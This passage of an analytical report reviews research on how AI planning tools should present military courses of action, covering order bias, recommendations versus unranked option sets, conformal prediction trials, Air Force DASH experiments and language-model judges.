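Each staff sees one list and makes one decision, so even in random order, the course of action (COA) at the top may benefit from its position. But shuffling stops the model's drafting habits from determining which COA gets that advantage. If a model tends to write the frontal attack first, frontal attacks will no longer have the advantage in every operation. The software can also display a truthful note that the order means nothing, which leaves the staff no reason to infer a preference from it.

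Varying the order between officers does more to keep position from skewing the staff's overall choice. Suppose nine officers see three equally good COAs, and each officer has a 40% chance of choosing the one listed first and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others. If all nine see the same order, the first COA gets 3.6 votes on average and the others get 2.7 each. If each COA appears first for three officers, all three average 3 votes. Each officer is as biased as before, but the biases no longer add up to apparent agreement on one COA.

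This works only if the officers record their preferences before they talk. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares AI agents with people choosing from a list of 48 titles. It warns that when agents see one another's recommendations, even a small position bias could lead a whole group to settle on whatever appeared at the top early on. The same data suggest that position bias may be stronger in people than in the agents. In a headquarters, the first officer to speak could pass a preference caused by list order on to everyone else.

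If each officer sees the COAs in a different order and they are numbered by position, one officer's COA 1 may be another's COA 3, and the meeting will be chaotic. If each COA keeps the same number for everyone, officers can still see the original order. Naming the COAs after terrain features, such as River and Ridge, avoids both problems.

The commander is a single reader, so no one else's opposite bias can offset the commander's own. The staff can reduce the effect of order by briefing one criterion at a time, for example how long each COA takes and then what losses to expect from each. The order of the criteria might then matter, but *The immunity of users' item selection from serial position effects* found that changing the order of an item's attributes did not affect which item people chose.

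In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them judge it, so little would have been lost by shortening them. Making all COA descriptions the same length is meant to remove that cue. But COAs differ in complexity, so a strict word count forces the software to pad a simple plan or leave out part of a complicated one, and the missing part may be the one that fails. It makes more sense to require the same information about each COA and set a maximum length.

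Fixed headings do this. Here are the three COAs again, with invented figures and in random order:

| | Ridge | Split | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the town | 9 to 14 hours | 6 to 12 hours | 5 to 8 hours |
| Vehicles lost in simulation | 10 to 20 | 15 to 30 | 15 to 35 |
| Main weakness | Steep tracks slow resupply | The two battalions cannot support each other | All supplies cross one bridge |
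| Depends on | Dry weather | Radio contact between the routes | The bridge surviving |

The river road is still the fastest, but the staff can now see that it depends on a bridge and may lead to the most vehicle losses. The heading for weaknesses made the software supply a caveat it had left out before. But the software still determines which weakness to mention, and the format gives a minor drawback as much space as a fatal one. An officer from the relevant section needs to check each entry.

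A planning tool should keep words such as "may" and "might" if one COA really is less certain than another, because removing them would discard useful information. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the model's wording to its calculated confidence, so that it expressed doubt only when that confidence was low. People's estimates came closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tool should express doubt on the same scale for every COA, as the ranges in the table do.

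Warning readers about slant is much less effective than removing it. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% chose a promoted book, not significantly below the 61.2% without a warning. An on-screen reminder to officers that a planning tool's options are unranked would probably achieve little if the text still favoured one.

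Before a tool reaches a staff, designers can check whether its lists still imply a preference. They could show the lists to officers who know nothing about the operation and ask which COA the writer seems to prefer. With three COAs and 30 officers, about ten should name each one by chance. If 20 name the same COA, something in the list is suggesting a preference. Repeating the test with the order reversed would show whether position or wording was responsible.

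Shuffling and fixed headings don't remove decoys, and may even help a throwaway COA by giving it the same space and layout as a serious one. The staff has to take decoys off the list. The most obvious are COAs that another COA matches or beats on every criterion. For each COA that remains, the officers can ask what priorities or enemy action would make it the best choice. If they cannot think of any, it should not go to the commander as an option.

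## Whether people choose better from a recommendation or from a set of options

People who receive a correct recommendation generally choose at least as well as people who receive only information. When the recommendation is wrong, people tend to choose worse than those given only information, and sometimes worse than those given no help. Offering several options can reduce the harm from a wrong answer, but it lowers accuracy on easy cases, where a single answer would have been enough. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, targeting simulations and image-labelling tasks. Nearly all of these tasks have a right answer that the researchers know, which is seldom true of a choice between courses of action (COAs).

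### Recommendations compared with information

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long compared displays that describe a situation with displays that recommend what to do.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Some received status information, some received a recommendation and some received both. Performance differed little between the groups when the aids were right. Wrong information from the aids harmed performance least among people who had only status information. The task resembles a missile crew's work more than a staff's, because each aircraft needed one quick judgement from a few known facts.

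In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern among pilots. The 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended how to respond. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made both groups do worse than the pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The estimates are rough because each group had only nine pilots, and a pilot losing lift has far less time than a planner. The closest military parallel is probably a commander reading options within seconds of a new report.

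Planning a route around bad weather is closer to staff work, because the planner has to trade off safety, fuel and time. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots replan flights with one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first version, pilots sketched a route and the software calculated the consequences. The second could also search for routes within limits that the pilot set, and the third proposed a route automatically. In one scenario the proposed route was poor because the software ignored uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received the proposal automatically were more likely to accept the poor route than pilots who had sketched their own, even though both groups had the same sketching tools. A staff has more people and more time than a pilot in the air, but a planner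 who asks an AI tool for a COA before drawing one is in much the same position as the pilots who received the automatic proposal.

The study closest to a headquarters setting is *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007). Its 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. One aid organised information about the units, while three others recommended pairings as a long list, a short list or a single choice. People worked faster with reliable aids than by hand. With the more reliable set of aids, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, in all three formats. Listing several pairings therefore did not by itself protect people from the software's mistakes. With the less reliable aids, wrong information also reduced accuracy. Matching units to targets is only a small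 part of a course of action.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) pooled 18 experiments. As automation did more of the work, people performed better when it functioned properly and worse when it failed. They also understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely to appear where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. An AI planning tool makes that move when it goes from reporting how each course of action performed to recommending one.

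These studies disagree on two points. Crocoll and Coury saw little advantage in a correct recommendation over correct information, whereas in the pooled results people did better with more automation when it worked. Wrong status information did fairly little harm in the air-defence task, but it left Sarter and Schroeder's pilots worse off than having no aid. Status information also hurt the performance of Rovira and colleagues' participants when the aids were often wrong. A table of simulation results with no recommended COA can still mislead a staff if the results are wrong.

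A tool that is nearly always right will mislead a staff less often, but the officers may be less ready to catch its errors. Rovira and colleagues found the gap between recommendations and information with the more reliable aids. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera similarly reported that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

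### How a shortlist can contain the right answer at a chosen rate

Most of the human-factors experiments set a recommendation against facts, with no list of alternatives. An unranked option set falls somewhere in between. Much of the recent research on such sets uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a list of possible answers. The list is short when the model is confident and longer when it is unsure, and the developer chooses how often it must contain the right answer. For a rate of 90%, the steps are as follows:

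1. The developer gathers cases with known answers that the model did not see in training, say 99 photographs of vehicles.
2. For each photograph, the developer takes the confidence that the model gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. A photograph of a tank that the model called a tank with 70% confidence scores 0.3. High scores mean the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.8.
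4. For a new photograph, the software lists every answer that scores 0.8 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives at least 20% confidence.

If the cutoff is 20% and the model gives 55% to a tank, 30% to a howitzer and 15% to a truck, the list contains the tank and the howitzer. If it gives 95% to the tank, the list contains only the tank. If no answer reaches 20%, the list is empty and the developer has to decide what the user should see.

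The method works because the right answer for the new photograph also has a score, which is equally likely to fall at any place in the order when it joins the other 99. That score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the hundred, in which case the list includes the right answer. This holds even if the model's confidence figures are inaccurate, though a poor model needs longer lists to reach 90%.

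The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, which would no longer be true if an enemy started disguising howitzers as trucks. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, also point out that the 90% is an average over many cases, although people sometimes read it as a guarantee about the case in front of them. If the lists contain the right answer 97.5% of the time for the easy four-fifths of the photographs but only 60% of the time for the hard fifth, where an officer most needs them, the average is still 90%.

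A conformal set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely. Hullman and colleagues consider this a drawback compared with accurate probabilities, because the user has to find some way to choose among them. Supporters of unranked options might see that as the purpose of offering a set. Both could be right, since a doctor choosing between two diagnoses wants to know the odds, but a commander choosing between two sound plans may need to think about priorities that aren't in the model.

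Applying the method directly to COAs would be difficult because the developer would need a set of past operations, each labeled with the right COA, and no army has one. Even with good records, the outcome of an operation would be an unreliable guide to whether the COA was right. Hullman and colleagues warn against judging a decision only by its outcome, because someone can choose the most likely diagnosis and still be wrong. A commander can likewise choose the plan with the best odds and lose. They also object that plain accuracy treats all errors as equally serious, and this objection is even stronger when the decision concerns an attack.

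### Trials of conformal sets

Trials with human participants show that conformal sets can help, but it is less clear whether a set beats a single answer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer equally often, and did not show how the model ranked the answers.

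On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three answers. On the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and their length indicated how sure the model was. With a less efficient version that produced slightly longer sets, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently save time.

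Cresswell and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the model's first answer, so their trial doesn't show whether a set is better than a recommendation. The two seem to overlap, since the sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which is effectively a recommendation. A planning tool could copy this by showing one COA when it is far ahead on the approved criteria and several when they are close. On two of the three tasks, though, the model's first answer was right more often than the people using its sets. Where the model was weak, as with photographs of bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with its sets than without help.

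Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared sets with a single answer in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. People with no help got 41% right, compared with 63% for those who saw the model's first answer, 64% for those who saw its first ten and 66% for those who saw a conformal set. The first two aids came with confidence figures. The conformal set omitted these but still ranked its labels by the model's confidence, so position may have influenced what people chose.

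The results behind those averages varied widely. Twelve of each person's photographs had heavy blur, frost or similar distortion that was absent from the data the researchers used to calibrate the model's sets. The table gives the share of these photographs that people labelled correctly.

| Distorted photographs | Model's first answer right | People with one answer | People with ten answers | People with a conformal set |
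|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 0% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 10% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

When the model's first answer was right, a single answer beat the set by 10 percentage points. When the first answer was nearly always wrong, the set was better by 28 points in one group of photographs and 10 in the other. By these figures, the set is better overall if more than about a third of the cases are hard. Half of the photographs in the trial were hard by design, so the overall result somewhat overstates the set's advantage.

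People with no aid got 24% and 52% of the two hard groups right. The single answer therefore made people less accurate in both groups, just as bad commands made Sarter and Schroeder's pilots perform worse. The set helped in the first group and made almost no difference in the second. People also did worse with long sets. On hard photographs without distortion, they got 74% right when the sets were fairly short and 53% when the sets averaged about 50 labels. Part of that gap may arise because the model produces longer sets for harder photographs, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that people also found it tiring to search so many labels.

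A staff would never face 91 COAs in one meeting, and its officers know far more about their subject than these participants did about obscure image labels. The split between easy and hard cases is the result that best applies to staff work, and it also helps explain why other studies disagree. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians did no better on average with several options than with one recommendation, but gains on some cases and losses on others can cancel out in such an average.

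People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to use their display again, and the averages were nearly the same: $1.70 for one answer, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for the conformal set. Jarrett (2010), in *How to give advice*, describes an experiment in which Dalal and Bonaccio offered hundreds of students different kinds of advice on fictional decisions, such as which job to apply for. The students especially valued information, and Jarrett concludes that advisers should at least supply it along with any recommendation. A military staff does this at a decision briefing, but the students rated their satisfaction and did not have to face the consequences of a choice.

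### Holding people to the shortlist

In the trials by Cresswell, Zhang and their colleagues, people could give any answer, even one outside the set. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted blurry or noisy images into 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock. The strict version of their system required people to choose from the conformal set, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and choose a category outside it.

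At every setting worth using, people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose outside it. The freedom to choose outside the set helps only when the set lacks the right answer and the person knows it. That happened less often than people getting the answer wrong when the set contained the right one. People working alone got 76.0% right and the model alone got 84.8%, so they were often overruling a model that was more accurate than they were. A staff that knew more than its software might do better with the freedom to choose outside the set.

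Strict sets can also harm people who would have been right, because nobody can choose the correct answer if the set leaves it out. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, worked out how to keep such cases below a limit that the designer sets. Using answers from two earlier studies, they found that reducing this kind of harm also reduced overall accuracy. A hospital or an army might accept lower accuracy to avoid cases in which, for example, a doctor has the right diagnosis but cannot enter it.

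In the newest large trial, people took actions instead of labelling images, which makes it the closest of these experiments to planning. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire on a map of 100 squares. On each turn the player put out one burning square, and then the fire spread partly by chance. As in a battle, each choice changed the situation for the next one. The player's score was the number of healthy squares left at the end.

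An AI agent that had learned the game rated every burning square. The software rescaled the ratings so that the best square had 1 and the worst 0, and let the player choose any square within a set margin of the best. It also gave the other squares a small random boost, which made the best margin easier to find. With ratings of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.60 and a margin of 0.1, the player could choose among the first three. A margin of 0 in effect left only the AI's choice, and a margin of 1 let the player choose any burning square. The squares the software ruled out stayed visible in faded colours.

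With the best margin, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant. The AI alone therefore did about 28% better than players with a free choice, so most of the gain came from stopping people making moves that the AI rated badly. The last 2% came from letting them choose among the moves it rated well. That 2% may be slightly too high, since the researchers appear to have picked the best margin from the same games in which they measured its advantage.

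A staff that always accepted a tool's first choice would do exactly as well as the tool alone. Here, people choosing from a short set of nearly equal options did a little better than the AI alone. But Straitouri and colleagues did not test a group that saw the AI's recommendation and could refuse it, nor did they report separately on the turns when the AI's first choice was a mistake. They call the task a toy game. It had one objective that everybody shared, whereas two COAs with nearly equal scores may require very different sacrifices.

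Doctrine also rules out the strict version for a commander, who need not choose from anyone's list. A staff could agree to wargame only COAs from the tool's shortlist, but it would need some way to add a plan the software had missed. Any such exception makes the system lenient, and lenient sets gave weaker results. A headquarters would also have to find its own margin, and a division might have only a few exercises a year in which to do this, compared with the thousands of games the wildfire researchers had.

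### Ranges of outcomes for each plan

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) suggests a form of conformal prediction that suits planning better. The software would give a range of likely outcomes for each action, without trying to identify the "right" one. The paper sets out the mathematics, starting from the cautious rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome within its range is least bad.

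Suppose the brigade is likely to lose between 10 and 40 vehicles on the river road, and between 20 and 30 on the high ground. The cautious rule favours the high ground, because its worst likely loss is 30 vehicles rather than 40. A commander with reserves might still prefer the road, where the loss could be only 10. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) looks for the rule that gives the smallest loss on average, which could lead to a different choice from the same forecasts. The ranges alone do not determine which route is better, and a tool that applied either rule would be recommending one. A tool that showed only the ranges would leave the commander to decide how much risk to accept.

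Getting trustworthy ranges is the hard part, because an army sees only the result of the COA it carried out. Developers could calibrate the ranges on simulated battles, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulation. If the simulation left out the weather, nine in ten ranges could contain the simulated result while far fewer contained the real one.

### West Point cadets and AI advice

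Most participants in these trials were members of the public, and officers might respond differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this by comparing 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group had answered the same questions in 2022, and the researchers included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

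Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, after their first answer, they received advice from a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having completed extensive testing and training or still going through it. They could then keep their answer or change it. The advice was sometimes wrong. The main analysis used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

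Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following it at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' odds of making this mistake were therefore about two-fifths of the public's.

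The two groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI recommended and had nothing to change. If so, cadets rejected good advice much less than 44% of the time. The analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of all rounds, the 236 cadets would have had about 519 such rounds, which is almost exactly the number in the analysis.

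Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person mattered little to the cadets. If officers behave the same way, an honest record of a planning tool's accuracy could help them decide how far to trust it.

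Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the other group. They also knew more about AI, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were student volunteers in their early twenties who received a small amount of course credit, while the officers on a division staff are older and have their own habits.

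More importantly for the choice between ranking and listing, each cadet received a single piece of advice, not a set of options. The task could not have tested sets, because it had only two possible answers, and listing both "friend" and "enemy" would have told the cadet nothing. One argument against recommendations is that officers will defer to the machine. The results make that fear look somewhat less serious for a quick judgement that an officer can check by eye. A staff can rarely check a course of action that way, because it has to wargame the plan to find the flaw.

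### Staffs with AI in wargames

There is less evidence on whole teams. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame on July 18, 2025, in which the instructors barred the players from using AI at first because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team turned to the software as soon as it was allowed, and the flawed plan it received delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose. The early ban did not prevent anchoring, which suggests that a period without AI helps only if the staff uses that time to form its own view.

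A second exercise, on July 1, went differently. Officers on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from the same AI system. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first one, so they did not stick to its first answer. But Taiwan did not come up in the students' discussion or the software's output, though the facilitator thought it essential. Wilcox and Metcalf think this shows that the AI failed to widen the group's thinking.

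Neither exercise had a comparison group or tested an option set against a recommendation, but a set might not have helped. Five proposals from the same model might all have left out Taiwan, because nothing in the scenario or the students' papers mentioned it. Five plans might also all have ignored resource limits, as the first team's plan did. Army doctrine already requires a COA to be feasible with the forces at hand before the staff compares it with others. A tool that applied this test before displaying its output, whether one COA or several, could have spared the team half an hour of work on a plan it could not carry out.

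## Whether an AI tool's ranking is accurate enough to show

Correct recommendations generally help people and wrong ones harm them, so a tool's ranking is worth showing only if it is right often enough. The accuracy required depends on how well the staff would have chosen without the ranking.

### The break-even accuracy

Let *a* be the chance that the tool's first choice is the best course of action (COA). The staff ends up with the best COA with probability *r* after right advice, *w* after wrong advice and *u* with an unranked set. Showing the ranking helps if:

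a·r + (1 − a)·w > u

When r is larger than w, this is the same as a > (u − w) / (r − w). Suppose the staff finds the best COA 90% of the time after right advice (r), 20% after wrong advice (w) and 50% with an unranked set (u). The tool's accuracy (a) must then be more than 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. These values are invented, and other plausible ones would change the threshold considerably.

| Staff | r | w | u | The tool must be right more than |
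|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 43% of the time |
| Compares COAs well without help | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 71% |
| Often catches the tool's mistakes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Has no time to compare three COAs and would otherwise guess | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 33% |

A staff with no time to compare courses of action has little to lose, so it gains from any tool that does better than picking one of three at random. A division that skips the wargame may be in that position. A staff that compares courses of action well has more to lose, and if u were higher than r, no level of accuracy would justify showing the ranking.

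The formula counts choosing the second-best COA as a complete failure, even if it would lose only one more vehicle than the best. The same mistake matters far more if the second-best COA would lose a battalion. Designers could instead define r, w and u as the average quality of the COA chosen, but they would need a scale of quality that the commander accepts.

To measure u, researchers would give staffs unranked COAs for problems with a known best answer and count how often they chose it. To measure r and w, they would give other staffs the same COAs with a ranking that is right for some problems and wrong for others. All the groups need the same problems, because a tool may be right mainly on easy ones, where the staff needed no help. The share of wrong rankings should also match the real tool's, since officers who see many errors will trust the ranking less. With a tool that is right 90%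 of the time, 1,000 decisions would include only about 100 with wrong advice, but telling a success rate of 60% from one of 50% takes nearly 390 decisions in each group.

Measuring *a* requires only the tool and the answers, with no staffs. On 100 problems, a measured accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. All four numbers are hard to measure because it is hard to find problems where somebody knows which COA is best.

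### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has published figures on AI-made courses of action from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH is a series of two-week events in Las Vegas where software firms build tools alongside military operators.

In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, the tools had to find the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as the human crews, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

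The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI software generated ten courses of action (COAs) in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said some of the software's COAs were not completely viable. He gave the example of a COA that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

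DASH 3, in September 2025, required fuller courses of action (COAs) that included supporting assets such as refuelling and air defence suppression. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's COAs viable and tactically valid. Of the human operators' COAs, 48% met the same standard. The operators typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

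The 97% figure comes from the best of several tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that its vendor had normalised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative material. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, under deliberate stress. One, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the experiment was a two-week sprint rather than a full deployment. People also had to simulate the weather by hand, and one operator described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions".

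These conditions favoured the software, so the gap between 97% and 48% probably overstates its advantage over a practised staff on a familiar problem. But a headquarters could similarly prepare its own data before an operation, and the software would then keep the part of its advantage that came from prepared data.

Results from 2026 mostly concern speed. In May the Air Force combined tools from the earlier events in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the data were still being analysed and early trends showed much faster decisions. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with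 AI, Space Force Integration* describes another DASH in July, in which tools recommended actions against targets and generated COAs. Henley's fuller account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no viability rate to compare with the 97%.

### Viable COAs and the best COA

According to Richards and Arrington, the DASH 3 rating essentially measures whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. That is close to the Army's screening criteria, whereas a ranking depends on the evaluation criteria.

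A viability test gives three viable COAs the same score in all six possible orders, so it doesn't measure how well a tool ranks them. A tool that scores 97% might rank COAs very well, or it might order them at random. Random ordering would put the best of three first only a third of the time, which is below the 43% that the first example requires.

Based on the DASH 2 numbers, the staff would still have many solutions to compare after discarding the invalid ones. If 70% of 300 solutions to a problem were valid, the staff would have 90 to discard and 210 to compare. At 90% validity, they would have only 30 to discard but 270 to compare. Higher validity makes the list safer but doesn't help the staff choose from it.

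One type of MASH tool ranked the capabilities best suited to each effect a commander might want, and another then built a COA around each ranked pairing in turn. The Air Force has not published a measure of how good that order was. Evaluators could measure this by ranking the viable COAs themselves, against stated priorities and without seeing the software's order, then checking how often their first choice matched the software's.

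A high viability rate has some bearing on whether to show a ranking. Wrong advice does less harm when every COA on the list can work, because a staff that accepts a wrong first choice gets a worse plan than it could have had, but probably not a disastrous one. The formula reflects this only if it measures the quality of the choice.

### Language models as judges of plans

A planning tool can rank courses of action (COAs) by asking a language model which is better. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. They have tested judges on many kinds of work, but seldom on COAs.

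*WARBENCH* (2026) comes close to this subject, but it too tests whether a COA is acceptable. Three military law experts turned legal principles into checklists, which a language model uses to assess COAs written by other models.

The best evidence on agreement with military planners concerns mission analysis, the step before COA development. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four planners with joint professional military education checked each of ten AI-written briefs against 19 requirements. The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts, and their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, acting as judge, matched the majority on 78% of the other 164 verdicts, which made it about as consistent with the planners as they were with one another.

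Each of those verdicts was a yes-or-no answer to a question with written criteria. Planners asked which of three whole COAs is best would have less guidance and might well agree less often. If experts disagree on which COA is best, a tool cannot match all of them, and a low score against one expert may be weak evidence about the tool's quality.

Scores also varied by the model used as judge. On the same scale, GPT-5.6 scored 0.54 against the planners' majority, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.43 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 0.34. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same sample to choose the wording of the judge's instructions, which may have raised GPT-5.6's score slightly. Pairs of these judges disagreed on 15% to 20% of individual verdicts but ranked ten competing models in nearly the same order. Most of the disagreements cancelled out because each model's average rested on more than 2,700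 verdicts, whereas a staff that ranks three COAs once does not get the benefit of that averaging.

Measured agreement can also overstate how much two raters really agree. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a judge's and a human expert's ratings of 180 outputs had a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. But the expert could see the judge's scores while rating, so anchoring probably raised the figure.

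In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for expert votes by creating pairs of plans in which one was known to be worse. They planted one flaw in a copy of each of 1,858 experiment plans from published machine-learning papers, usually changing about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder plan from each pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. Claude Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right both times on only 43% of pairs.

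These scores probably understate what the models can do with ordinary plans. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, and human reviewers thought only about 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw. But ranking COAs may be harder, because two COAs for the same mission differ throughout and may both be free of mistakes.

The models did worse when they scored each plan alone from 0 to 100. Opus 5 put the sounder plan ahead 68.8% of the time this way, compared with at least 86% when it saw both plans, counting each order of presentation separately. If a staff that compares COAs well needed a tool that was right more than 71% of the time, as in the table, a tool with these accuracies would be accurate enough when it compared COAs side by side but not when it scored them one by one. With only two COAs, a staff's unaided success rate should be fairly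 high, since even a guess is right half the time.

Models that chose the flawed plan often did so because it looked more specific, more open about its methods or more conventional. An AI tool with the same biases might favour the COA with the most detailed timetable, or a frontal attack because that appears most often in its training data.

#### Changes of order

How much the order of the options affects a language model's verdict depends on the model and on how close the options are. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), seven models compared pairs of answers to everyday questions. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the five models from 2026, beyond the changes that came from asking again in the same order. For the two older models, it changed 37 and 21 in 100.

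The order of the options matters again when the comparison is harder. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the parties and their arguments in legal cases changed 14% to 17% of GPT-5.1's decisions, and up to 58% for a much smaller model. GPT-5.1 chose the first party about half the time, so its decisions were unstable rather than steadily biased toward one position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts across four models when they had to pick a winner.

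COAs that have passed screening are likely to be close in quality, so the results on everyday questions may be too encouraging. A tool can compare each pair of COAs in both orders to see whether the verdict changes. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that verdicts that changed with the order were right 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, while those that stayed the same were right 60% to 69% of the time. A tool could therefore show two COAs as tied when the verdict changes with the order, but its other verdicts would still often be wrong.

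Comparing every pair becomes expensive with long lists, since 300 courses of action make 44,850 pairs. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper models that return a probability for each answer without writing any text. The typical language model cost 37 times as much, but all eight cheaper models still showed bias when the answers were swapped.

Each of the five 2026 language models also tended to judge the better answer less favorably when the researchers padded it with extra words. People in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had more confidence in longer explanations, so a long COA description could raise the staff's confidence in a COA while lowering the software's ranking of it.

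#### Repeated runs

A model may also give a different verdict when asked the same question again. The five 2026 models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on everyday questions.

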